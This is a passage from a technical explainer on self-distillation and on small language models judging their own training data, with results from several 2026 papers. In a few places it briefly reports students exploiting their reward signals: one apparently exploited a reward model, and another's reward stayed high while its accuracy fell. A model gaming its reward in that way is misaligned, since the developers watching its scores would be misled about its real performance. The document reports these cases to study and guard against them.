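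$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the extra material and $y$ the student's answer. $P_S$ stands for the student's probabilities and $P_0$ for the self-teacher's, which come from a frozen copy of the original model. In words, the student answers without help, and the loss measures how much more probable its answer is to the student than to the copy that has the help. The self-teacher writes nothing during training and only assigns probabilities to the student's text.

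Suppose the student has written "96 − 29 =" and, by failing to account for the borrowed ten, gives 7 a probability of 95% as the next digit and 6 only 5%. The self-teacher, which has solution A in its prompt, might use it to give 6 a probability of 90% and 7 only 10%. The expected loss at this digit is then $0.95\log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05\log(0.05/0.90)$, or about 2.0, and training makes 6 more likely. If the self-teacher doesn't use A, its probabilities match the student's, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing from this digit. If it uses A incorrectly, training can make a correct step less likely.

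So the student's judgment matters even though it never outputs an explicit verdict. The student has to identify the part of the solution that is relevant to the next token and follow it, even when it would otherwise predict something else. A small model may not do this reliably.

### A self-teacher that loses the answer

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested SDFT on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The students learned chemistry, a mixture of four sciences, tool use or medicine from worked examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples was the main comparison. These are the scores on two of the tasks:

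| Training | Chemistry: 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | Tool use: 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% | 40.2% | 57.7% | 66.0% |
| Self-distillation | 38.5% | 53.6% | 65.9% | 24.7% | 51.5% | 57.7% |
| Checked rewrites by Qwen2.5 7B | 63.7% | 67.1% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Checked rewrites by Qwen2.5 14B | 59.4% | 65.3% | 67.7% | 56.7% | 55.7% | 68.0% |

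In chemistry, self-distillation trailed ordinary fine-tuning by 2.9 points at 3B, 11.3 at 1.5B and 18.3 at 0.5B. Averaged over all four tasks, the self-distilled model's score was about 98% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's at 3B, 79% at 1.5B and 72% at 0.5B. In medicine, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 0.5B model's score from 26.7% to 16.0%, while self-distillation left it unchanged.

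To find out why, Koh and colleagues had the small models write out what a self-teacher would otherwise express only as probabilities. They gave each model the question and the correct response, and asked it to restate the response in its own words with the same final answer. On tool use, only 60% of the rewrites had the right answer on average, even though it was in the prompt, and 8.2% had lost the reasoning.

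Their remedy is to use a slightly larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5 7B or 14B, for the rewriting instead of the student. A program compares each rewrite's final answer with the known one and discards the rewrite if they differ. The student then trains on the remaining text in the ordinary way.

| Average over four tasks and three sizes | New task | 14 tests of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
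| Untrained | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.2% | 40.5% |
| Self-distillation | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| Checked rewrites by 7B | 56.4% | 41.7% |
| Checked rewrites by 14B | 56.4% | 41.8% |

Students trained on the rewrites learned more and forgot slightly less than students given ordinary fine-tuning. But in medicine, no training method beat the untrained 3B model's score of 57.5%. Each result comes from a single run. The tool-use scores are all multiples of 1/97, which suggests that the test had 97 questions and that one answer changes the score by about one percentage point.

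### The check or the larger writer

Unlike self-distillation, the rewriting method uses a larger model to write the text and a program to check it, and the student trains on that fixed text instead of its own attempts. The prompt doesn't seem to matter much, because the student still learned 19 points less on average from self-distillation with the same rewriting prompt.

In chemistry, the 7B model kept the right answer in 99.0% of its rewrites, so the program's check removed only 1% of them. The students averaged 66.8%, compared with 52.7% for self-distillation. Because the check removed so little, nearly all of that gain must come from using a larger model to write the text or from training on fixed text.

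There were more errors for the check to remove on tool use. The 7B model's rewrites were right 84.1% of the time, so changing the writer cut the errors from about 40% to 16%, and the check removed the rest. Koh and colleagues also tried leaving out the check. They report that using it consistently improved the results, but they show the effect in a chart and don't give its size.

It would be useful to put the student's own rewrites through the same check, an experiment missing here. Of 1,000 tool-use examples, about 600 would pass, compared with 841 from the 7B model. The student would then train only on right answers, without any larger model. It might still do worse than with the 7B model's examples, because it would have fewer examples and the program doesn't check the reasoning, but these results don't show how much worse.

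When the same larger models (7B and 14B) answered the questions without seeing the worked solutions, and their answers went through the same check, the students improved by 8.5 and 5.7 points less than they did with the rewrites. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data, since a model without the solutions gets more questions wrong and the check removes more of its examples.

The most accurate writer, Gemma 4 31B, did not produce the best students either. It kept the right tool-use answer 99.3% of the time, but its students averaged 56.0%, about the same as the 7B model's (55.7%) and below the 14B model's (60.1%). Koh and colleagues attribute this to how well the text fitted the students, which assigned higher probability to text from their own model family. In chemistry, however, Qwen3.5 27B produced slightly better students than Qwen2.5 14B, even though its text fitted them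 less well.

### Learning from failed programs

Self-distillation looks better when the alternative is reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench and checked each program with unit tests. When a program failed, the self-teacher received the error output, along with a passing program if the student had produced one in another attempt at the same problem. The self-teacher then assigned new probabilities to every token of the failed program.

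Standard GRPO gives all the tokens of a program the same credit or blame. Self-distillation can assign blame to only the line that caused a crash. Qwen3 8B reached 48.8% this way, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 27.9% before training. The training and final grading seem to have used the same 131 problems, with half of the grading tests hidden during training, so these figures are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

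Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO shrank as the models got smaller. It was slight for the smaller Qwen3 models, and in the older Qwen2.5 family, self-distillation beat GRPO at 7B but lost to it at 1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that a model must be good enough at learning from its prompt before it can teach itself. A mixture that gave GRPO 90% of the weight did much better than self-distillation alone on the 0.6B model, but slightly worse on stronger models.

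Two other results show that the self-teacher is fragile even at 8B. When it always used the student's latest parameters, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%. A frozen self-teacher reached 48.8%, and one that changed only slowly reached 50.6%. Including the student's failed attempt in the self-teacher's prompt lowered the trained student's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. With the attempt included, the self-teacher reproduced the original error output in 30% of cases, compared with 10% without it.

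### Guidance from itself or from a larger model

For a very small student, its own guidance may still be better than that of a larger model. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, compared the two without training any students. They sampled many answers to each question and looked at the points where the answers diverged. If token $j$ leads to a correct answer with probability $s_j$, and the student's average chance of success at that point is $\bar{s}$, then the ideal update to the student's score for the token is proportional to

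$$P_S(j)\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

The ideal update raises the probability of tokens that lead to success more often than average and lowers the probability of the others. Each teacher was scored by the cosine between the update it would cause and the ideal one, so a higher score means better guidance.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.047 as its own teacher when it could see a correct solution. Qwen3 teachers with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored between 0.016 and 0.018. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the self-teacher scored 0.040 and the larger teachers scored at most 0.015. For a 1.7B student on BoolQ, the 8B teacher scored higher than the self-teacher, at 0.053 compared with 0.028.

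All these cosines are close to zero, and their confidence intervals overlap. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a 0.6B model can follow a solution in its own style more easily than a large model's reasoning. But the small model had the solution, while the larger teachers saw only the question, so the comparison doesn't show what a 14B teacher would do with the same solution.

One variant tested the small model's judgment more directly by putting a wrong solution beside the correct one. The 0.6B model's cosine fell from 0.047 to 0.019 on BoolQ and from 0.040 to 0.027 on MMLU. On two hard competition problems, however, the same mixture gave the best guidance of all. Most teachers gave better guidance on the student's wrong answers than on its correct ones. Averaged over all eight teachers, the cosine for the 0.6B student on BoolQ was 0.044 on wrong answers and 0.011 on correct ones. The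 exception was the 0.6B self-teacher given one correct solution of its own, which guided the student about equally well on both.

### Measuring the self-teacher first

A developer can test a self-teacher before training by letting it answer the questions with the extra material and comparing its accuracy with the student's. In *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, He, Sieber and Saponati (2026) report that this gap predicts how much the student gains from training. They trained Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench with six kinds of prompt, ranging from no help to error messages plus a successful program. A straight line accounted for 95% of the variation in the gains, and each additional point of initial gap corresponded to about 1.5 more points of improvement.

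The same held across model sizes. With one kind of help and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the fitted line was

$$\text{gain} = 1.51 \times \text{gap} - 1.6$$

in percentage points. A self-teacher that does 10 points better than the student predicts a gain of 13.5 points, and one that does only 1 point better predicts none. Model size matters, on this account, because larger models get more out of the same help.

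The line should be treated with caution. It is based on only six prompts in one case and four models in the other. For Olmo 3 7B, the slope was 0.66 instead of 1.5, so a developer can't use a slope from another model family. The paper also reports a test that predicts each point from the others. This normally gives a worse fit than a line through all the points, but the paper reports the same fit for both.

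The results of Hübotter and colleagues for the same model and benchmark are harder to reconcile with the law. Before training, the self-teacher solved 42.4% of the problems with a successful program in its prompt, and 42.5% when the error output was added. The law therefore predicts almost no difference between the trained students, but the one trained without error output reached 42.6% and the one trained with it reached 48.3%. This is probably because error output is the only help available for problems the student has never solved. It can teach the student something on those problems even if the self-teacher still fails to solve them.

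The gap is therefore more useful for ruling out a hopeless self-teacher than for choosing between two good ones. It could also mislead on multiple-choice questions, where a self-teacher with the answer in its prompt can score 100% by copying a letter, and a student that sees only the question can't learn much from that.

### What each experiment supplied

The results at small sizes seem to conflict, but the experiments gave the self-teacher and its rival different information:

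| Experiment | What the self-teacher saw | What the rival method had | Result for the smallest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | A correct worked solution | The same solution | Far behind at 0.5B |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Error output and programs that passed | Pass or fail | Slightly ahead at 0.6B (Qwen3), behind at 1.5B (Qwen2.5) |
| Armandpour and colleagues | A correct solution | A larger model, but no solution | Better guidance at 0.6B |

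Koh and colleagues ran the hardest of the three tests because ordinary fine-tuning, their point of comparison, trains the student directly on the correct solution. A self-teacher that garbles part of that solution starts at a disadvantage, which it can overcome only by expressing the solution in a form the student learns from more easily. At 0.5B, it did not overcome the disadvantage. In the other two experiments, the self-teacher had information that the comparison method lacked, so it could do better even if it read that information poorly.

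In all three experiments, something other than the student had established what was correct. A developer who has correct solutions for training a very small student should therefore try ordinary fine-tuning or checked rewrites before self-distillation. If the developer has only tests and error messages, self-distillation is worth trying, preferably combined with the plain reward.

### Without outside help

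Some methods don't use an answer key. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher the model's own answers to related questions as examples in *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*. They trained on the 20% of questions where these examples changed the self-teacher's answer the most, because they considered large changes informative.

A large change can make an answer better or worse. Among the selected questions, Qwen3 4B's self-teacher corrected a wrong answer in 36% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23%. For Llama 3.1 8B, these figures were 26% and 27%, and the self-teacher was slightly less accurate than the model without the examples.

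The trained models still improved a little, from 58.5% to 60.4% for Qwen and from 52.3% to 53.3% for Llama after 250 updates. Llama's score then fell between 250 and 500 updates. Wang and colleagues think too many of Llama's own answers were wrong for them to serve as good examples. Counting corrected and spoiled answers on a labelled sample would reveal this before training and takes no more labels than auditing the student's verdicts.

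### Weighting targets by the student's own judgment

Another response to doubtful targets is to give them less weight. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, propose a method for Qwen3 4B and 8B that uses neither reference solutions nor an external judge:

1. The student writes one answer to each question.
2. The self-teacher sees the question and that finished answer, which the prompt describes as possibly useful or misleading. It assigns probabilities to each token of the same answer.
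3. A frozen copy of the original model rates the answer from 1 to 5.
4. The method turns the rating and the student's uncertainty into a weight, which scales the loss for the whole answer.

The judge's probabilities for the five ratings give a score $\bar{s}$, which is 0 for a most likely rating of 1 and 1 for a most likely rating of 5. They also give a confidence $c$, which is 0 if all five ratings are equally likely and 1 if the judge is certain. With $u$ for the student's average uncertainty about its tokens, also between 0 and 1, the weight is

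$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{s}\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u$$

Pan and colleagues want the student to learn most from answers the judge confidently approves and answers whose tokens the student was unsure about. Even an answer with the lowest rating still counts if the student was unsure about its tokens.

The danger is that the judge may be confident in a wrong answer. Suppose it gives solution C, which wrongly ends in 77, a score of 5 with a confidence of 0.9, and solution A a score of 4 with a confidence of 0.5. If the student's uncertainty is 0.1 for both, C gets a weight of 0.50 and A gets 0.24, so the wrong answer counts about twice as much.

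On 11 reasoning tests, the method raised the 4B model's average from 61.6% to 70.5% and the 8B model's from 74.6% to 76.7%. Both results beat the five other training methods tested, including some that used outside solutions or judges. More than a third of the 4B model's gain came from one test, SciBench, where its score rose from 35.8% to 70.7%. The untrained 8B model already scored 75.7% there. The 4B model may have learned to finish its answers or state them properly, but Pan and colleagues didn't analyse how often answers hit the length limit.

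The comparison of weights, on the 4B model, shows how little of the gain depended on the verdicts:

| Weight | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.6% |
| Score alone | 68.4% |
| Student's uncertainty alone | 69.9% |
| Score times confidence | 70.1% |
| Score times confidence, plus uncertainty | 70.5% |

Using uncertainty without the judge gave 8.4 of the 8.9 points of improvement, and adding the judge contributed about half a point in a single run. Pan and colleagues didn't test equal weights, but the score-only version comes close, because the judge gave a 4 or a 5 to at least 99.2% of the answers it rated in the training summaries they checked. That version improved by 6.9 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from self-distillation rather than from deciding which answers to trust.

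The judge's confidence was more informative than its score. In a sample of 200 answers, the score alone explained 21% of the variation in GPT-5.6 Sol's quality ratings, while score and confidence together explained 59%. However, no one checked those ratings against correct answers.

Pan and colleagues warn that the judge can confidently endorse wrong answers and may share the student's biases. In their own training run, accuracy peaked at step 150 and then declined, yet the judge confidently gave its top rating to a larger share of answers at step 300 than early in training. The judge was frozen throughout, so the student's answers had become easier for the judge to approve even though the student was not getting better at the tests. A developer who watched only the judge's ratings would have kept training past the peak.

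## Strengthening, combining or replacing the student's judgment

More ratings from the judge in Pan and colleagues' experiment would probably not have revealed the decline, because the judge was confident in its approval. Whether a remedy works depends on the kind of error behind the bad verdicts. Repeating a check can remove random errors, which vary from one check to the next. If the judge repeats the mistake that produced the answer, the error is shared, and removing it requires information from outside the student.

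### Repeated votes and abstention

The cheapest remedy is to have the student judge each answer several times. Suppose the weak judge's votes are independent, with a 90% chance of approving a correct answer and an 80% chance of approving a wrong one. For a pool that is 30% correct, different voting rules give these results:

| Rule for accepting an answer | $T$ | $F$ | $J$ | Kept answers that are correct |
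|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 32.5% |
| At least 3 of 5 votes | 99% | 94% | 0.05 | 31.1% |
| All 5 votes | 59% | 33% | 0.26 | 43.6% |
| At least 14 of 16 votes | 79% | 35% | 0.44 | 49.0% |

Taking a simple majority of the weak judge's votes makes its judgments worse. The judge approves most wrong answers on any single vote, so nearly all of them also get a majority. Voting works best when the required share of approvals is between 80% and 90%, and a developer needs labelled answers to find that range.

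The table is also a best case, because real votes on the same answer are not independent. For example, a student that always forgets the borrowed ten will approve the wrong answer 77 in all 16 votes. If the judge approves the same 80% of wrong answers and the same 90% of correct ones every time, all four rules keep the same answers.

Qi and colleagues used abstention, which means discarding an answer when the votes are split. This removes some random errors and loses some data, but it keeps 77, on which the votes are unanimous. A developer who sends only the split cases to a better judge should therefore also send a random sample of the unanimous ones.

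In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model is more accurate when it combines a vote among its answers with its own checks of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered each mathematics problem many times, checked each answer, and used both the vote and the checks to choose a final one. Compared with the vote alone, adding the checks changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points or less on three tests and lowered it from 14.3% to 10.7% on a fourth.

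### Criteria written for each question

A small judge may fail because its instructions are too vague. A judge asked "Is the calculation correct?" has to do the arithmetic, while one asked "Is the final answer 67?" only has to find a number. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a rubric for each question, which is a weighted list of specific criteria like the second example. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B then scored answers against the rubric.

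The 8B model both wrote the rubrics and answered the questions, and training alternated between the two tasks every 50 steps. In the answering phase, the small judge's score was the reward. In the other phase, a rubric earned a reward for separating a better answer from a worse one:

$$R = 0.7\,\big[s(a^+) - s(a^-)\big] + 0.3\,f$$

Here $s(a^+)$ and $s(a^-)$ are the judge's scores for the two answers under that rubric, and $f$ is 1 if the rubric is in a readable format and 0 otherwise. No person labelled the pairs. One method paired a current answer, treated as the better one, with an answer from 20 to 100 steps earlier, treated as the worse one. This works only while training is improving the model. If the model starts to get worse, the rubrics will come to favour worse answers.

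One question asked for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model's rubric had five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the solution "correctly calculates the maximum area". After training, the rubric put 80% of the weight on one criterion, that the answer is 144.

This makes judging much easier, but the 144 comes from the model itself. A student that gets 77 for the pens problem could write a rubric that requires 77, and the judge would mark down every correct answer. Rubrics can therefore remove random errors in applying vague instructions, but they don't remove shared errors and can even enforce them.

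The model trained with learned rubrics averaged 69.3% on 12 tests, compared with 66.7% when trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with rubrics from the original Qwen3-8B. The whole advantage comes from two programming tests. All three versions averaged about 68% on the other ten, so there is little sign that learned rubrics help outside programming.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the judge. Students averaged 67.9% when trained with a 0.6B-parameter judge, 69.3% with a 1.7B judge and 69.0% with a 14B judge. The abstract of a conference version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, gives 70.0% with the 0.6B judge and 69.5% for the main setting, which reverses the order. Judge size evidently made no reliable difference to the student.

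This is odd, because the judges differed greatly in ability. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well a judge picks out better answers, the rubrics scored 22.1% with the 0.6B judge and 67.6% with the 14B judge. A separate reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4% on the same test but produced the worst student, at 59.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that the student learned to exploit it. A judge's score on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a student. The figures compare trained models only with one another, so they don't show how much of any improvement came from good judging.

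### Training the student to verify

A developer with an answer key for some questions can use it to train the student as a judge. The method of Chen and colleagues works as follows:

1. The student writes several answers to each question, and a program labels them with the answer key.
2. The program discards unreadable answers, along with every question that the student got wrong on all attempts.
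3. It selects equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the student can't earn rewards by always giving the commoner verdict.
4. The student judges these answers and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the label.

The loop then repeats with new answers from the updated student. To test the result, Chen and colleagues had three Qwen2.5 students judge mathematics solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right:

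| Student | Before training | Trained only to answer | Trained only to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

If half of the solutions were correct, the trained 1.5B student would have a $J$ of 0.25 and the trained 7B student 0.39, both well above the weak judge's 0.10 but far below the stronger judge's 0.70. Learning to answer did little to improve the 1.5B student's judging and made the 3B student's worse, so a developer shouldn't assume that a student judges better because its answers have improved.

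Students trained only to verify answers solved problems about as well as students trained only to answer. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 1.5B student scored 21.7% after verification training and 20.2% after answer training. For the 7B student, the figures were 38.4% and 38.9%, and alternating between the two kinds of training raised its score to 40.3%. The trained 1.5B student's checks also became somewhat useful in voting, adding 1.2 and 1.4 points on the two tests with the clearest gains.

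Because the labels come from outside, this method can correct shared errors as well as random ones. But step 2 removes the questions that the student always gets wrong, which contain its most persistent mistakes. For example, if the student fails to account for the borrowed ten every time, its training data will never include 77 marked as wrong. A developer could restore some of these questions and balance them with correct solutions from a teacher, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

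The trained judge is most useful for questions without an answer key, because a key is the better filter where one exists. All of the evidence comes from mathematics, so the judge still needs to be audited on the new questions.

### Fitting the student's scores to another judge

For open-ended tasks such as advice or summaries, the outside information can be another model's marks. In June 2026, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict how GPT-5.4 would mark its answers. The student writes an answer and then gives itself marks from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 marks the same answer, and the reward is

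$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{d}{9}\right)^2$$

where $q$ is GPT-5.4's average mark for the first three qualities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the average gap between the two sets of marks. A gap of one mark makes the squared term 0.79, and a gap of four makes it 0.31. In a second phase, the method replaces the student's marks with GPT-5.4's and trains the student on those few tokens alone, which leaves the answer's text out of the training. The two phases alternate 15 times.

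Training on only 160 prompts raised the squared term from 0.63 to 0.73 on held-out prompts from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.3 marks instead of 1.8. Training with the reward alone reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. The student's marks also moved closer to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two judges it had not trained with, so it hadn't merely learned GPT-5.4's peculiarities.

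But a student can agree closely with the judge without being able to choose between answers. If the judge's marks always fell between 5 and 7, a student that gave every answer a 6 would reach at least 0.79. The trained student did better than this because its marks followed the judge's at both ends of the scale, but it could have achieved that by recognising which prompts are easy. Zhang and colleagues leave selection with these marks to future work, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

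The method can remove random error and the shared errors the external judge catches. It can't correct mistakes that both models make, and it teaches the student the judge's biases. The provider's terms on distillation may also apply.

### Using a stronger judge directly

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared several ways of getting a reward from a larger model. They took 200 questions and paired a correct solution with a wrong one to the same question, both written by the student. A signal succeeded if it gave the correct solution a strictly higher score. The pairs come from the same prompt, so a judge can't succeed merely by recognising easy questions. These are the success rates on GSM8K:

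| Judge | Probability of "Yes" | Mark out of 10, general rubric | Average token probability | Mark out of 10, reference answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 88.0% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 57.5% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 79.5% |

The "Yes" score is the judge's probability of answering "Yes", relative to "No", when asked whether the solution is right. It takes one token and did best with all three judges, even against marks from a judge that could see a reference answer. This is partly because a tie counts as a failure, and whole-number marks tie more often than probabilities. The judge's average token probability was unreliable. On competition problems, it picked the correct solution 93.6% of the time with Qwen3 8B but only 37.2% with Gemma 3 12B, which is worse than guessing.

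They then used the "Yes" score in reinforcement learning. The student below is Qwen3-0.6B, and the judge is Qwen3.5-9B. Each figure is the average accuracy over 32 attempts at the 30 problems of that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Reward | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Answer key, 919 problems | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| Judge, earlier AIME problems | 12.0% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
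| Judge, with 14,110 more problems | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Answer key and judge combined | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

The judge did slightly better than the answer key when both used only older AIME problems. Most of its advantage came from the extra problems, which the student could use without labels. An imperfect judge can therefore be more useful than an answer key if it covers many more problems.

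The paper overstates the advantage of its online rewards over training on fixed answers from GPT-4. For the 125-million-parameter Galactica student, fixed answers gave 36.0% on GSM8K, while the "Yes" score alone gave 33.1%. Only combining the "Yes" score with a separately trained reward model did better, at 40.7%.

A good judge didn't always keep the student stable. CodeGen-350M collapsed when it trained on Qwen3 8B's "Yes" score alone, although that judge had ranked 88% of the GSM8K pairs correctly before training. CodeGen-350M's reward stayed high while its accuracy fell. Adding an answer-key reward on a different, labelled set of problems prevented the collapse.

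An external judge can remove random errors and those shared errors that it doesn't make itself. A judge from the student's own family may have learned from similar data and make similar mistakes, and it may also prefer the family's style. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) distilled an 8B model into Qwen3-0.6B for summarising news. It used a grading panel of three models from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, because earlier work had found that judges favour models from their own family. Chaganti trusted a finding only if it held under each judge separately.

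The panel also graded 30 summaries against the wrong articles and called none of them faithful. Any developer can run this check to rule out useless judges, but Chaganti points out that passing it proves little, because a summary of a different article is much easier to spot than one invented detail.

A judge doesn't always need many human labels, as the self-labelling reward models of Huang and colleagues showed.

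### How quickly a trained judge goes out of date

A judge that learned from one model's answers may do worse on another's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using three judges of 8 to 24 billion parameters and three training methods. Each test item paired a correct and a wrong solution to a hard mathematics problem, both written by the same model. Some solutions came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and others from newer models that solved 42% to 50%.

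Judges trained on the older models' solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' solutions. Training on the newer solutions instead recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the newer solutions usually did worse on the older ones, so harder-to-spot mistakes by stronger models don't fully explain the drop.

A student changes in a similar way during successful training, as its answers get stronger. The judge therefore needs fresh labels just when its earlier results look most reassuring, but it doesn't need to be retrained from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training the existing judges on newer solutions, the remaining drop was at most 2.9 points, compared with 5.5 before.

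New questions reduced judges' accuracy even more than new answers did. In all but one case, judges were less accurate on questions they had not trained on, by as much as 10.2 points. If a pipeline will judge tens of thousands of answers to a fixed set of questions, it makes sense to draw the judge's training examples from those questions. The audit should then use questions the judge did not train on, or it will overestimate the judge's accuracy on the rest of the pool.

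### Answer keys and tests

An answer key doesn't depend on how any model solves the problem, so it removes both random and shared errors in the final answer. It doesn't check the working and would still accept solution D. The checking program can also have flaws that a student learns to exploit.

The larger problem is often that too few questions have labels. A developer with labels for only a tenth of the questions can combine them with a judge, as Shen and colleagues did, so that the labels are used to check answers on that tenth and the judge covers the rest.

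### A weak judge in front of a stronger one

When a stronger judge is expensive, the student can judge the answers first and pass on only those it accepts. Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 candidates are correct and the two judges from the running example make errors independently.

The weak judge accepts 27,000 correct and 56,000 wrong answers, so the stronger judge evaluates 83,000. It keeps 21,600 correct and 5,600 wrong answers, so 79.4% of the 27,200 it keeps are correct. Alone, the stronger judge would evaluate all 100,000 answers and keep 31,000, of which 77.4% would be correct. Adding the weak judge cuts calls to the stronger judge by 17%, but it also reduces the number of correct answers kept by 10%, from 24,000 to 21,600.

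If the developer can generate more candidates at little cost, the relevant measure is the number of calls to the stronger judge per correct example kept. Having the student judge candidates first reduces that number only from 4.17 to 3.84, so it saves money only if one of the student's verdicts costs less than 7% as much as one of the stronger judge's.

A different threshold would help more. If the student accepted 99% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, the stronger judge would evaluate 85,700 answers and keep 23,760 correct ones. The saving would be nearly as large, at 14%, and the loss of correct examples would shrink to 1%. A first filter should therefore reject only the answers that are almost certainly wrong.

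Shared errors between the judges change the result considerably:

| How the judges' errors relate | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21,600 | 5,600 | 79.4% |
| The weak judge accepts every wrong answer that the stronger one accepts | 21,600 | 7,000 | 75.5% |
| The same, and the stronger judge rejects every correct answer that the weak one rejects | 24,000 | 7,000 | 77.4% |
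| The judges never accept the same wrong answer | 21,600 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, the student discards correct answers but catches none of the stronger judge's mistakes, so the kept set has a larger share of wrong answers than it would without the student. In the third, the stronger judge would have rejected the same correct answers as the student, so adding the student loses no more of them. The only benefit of the first stage here is that the stronger judge has fewer answers to check. The last row shows why two mediocre judges with different weaknesses can be better than one good judge.

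An audit in which both judges assess the same labelled answers can show which row is closest to reality. The most useful measure is the share of wrong answers accepted by the stronger judge that the student also accepts. If the judges' errors are independent, this share should be about 80%. If it is close to 100%, the student removes almost none of the errors the stronger judge missed. This is more likely when combining two formats of the student's own verdict, as Song and colleagues did, than when combining two unrelated models.

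### Deciding what to ask of the student

The choice depends mainly on what else can establish correctness.

1. **An answer key or test suite covers the task.** Use it to remove wrong answers. The student can then choose among the correct ones for suitability, if a trial shows that its choices beat random ones.
2. **An external judge is available and affordable.** Audit it and the student on the same labelled answers. If the external judge is clearly better, let it decide on correctness and use the student only for suitability.
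3. **The external judge is too expensive for the whole pool.** Use the student as a first filter if it accepts nearly all correct answers, including those to hard problems. Otherwise, a smaller random sample of candidates for the external judge is simpler and may work as well.
4. **No other judge is available.** The student can judge alone if the whole interval for its within-prompt $J$ lies above zero. For a single round of fine-tuning, the kept set should also be clearly more accurate than the student already is.
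5. **The student's $J$ could plausibly be zero or negative, and nothing else can check correctness.** Don't filter by its verdicts. A few hundred more labels, or a better source of answers, will do more good.

In the fourth case, the developer should also calculate $J$ for the prompts on which the student's most common answer is wrong. If $J$ is negative on those prompts, more rounds will reinforce the mistakes, so the student should judge at most one round.

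An interval above zero isn't enough to make a judge worth using. With enough labels, even the weak judge would have one, but few developers would notice that judge's effect on the trained student.

### Comparisons worth running

A filter has earned its place only if the student trained on its output does better than students trained in simpler ways. Four other sets of training data make a useful comparison:

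- the whole pool, with no filter;
- a random subset of the same size as the kept set;
- a random subset with the same number of answers to each prompt as the kept set;
- a set of the same size chosen by an external judge or, on labelled questions, by the answer key.

If the student's choices beat the first random subset but not the second, the benefit comes from which prompts the filter favours, not from telling right answers from wrong ones. The result with the external judge shows how much a better filter could add. If even filtering with the answer key brings no improvement, errors in the data aren't limiting the student, and improving the judge would be wasted effort.

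All of these runs should have the same number of training steps, and the comparison should include the untrained student. The weak judge's 830 kept answers include 270 correct ones, while a random 830 would include about 249. A single pair of training runs is unlikely to detect the effect of 21 more correct examples, so measuring differences this small requires several runs.

### Fresh labels and reasons to stop

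Before each new round, the developer should label a sample of the current student's answers and recalculate $T$ and $F$. If the budget is tight, the developer can label only 200 accepted answers to estimate what share of the kept set is correct. If that share is 77%, the 95% interval is about 6 percentage points either way. This sample doesn't measure how many correct answers the judge is discarding, so the developer should occasionally label some rejected answers too.

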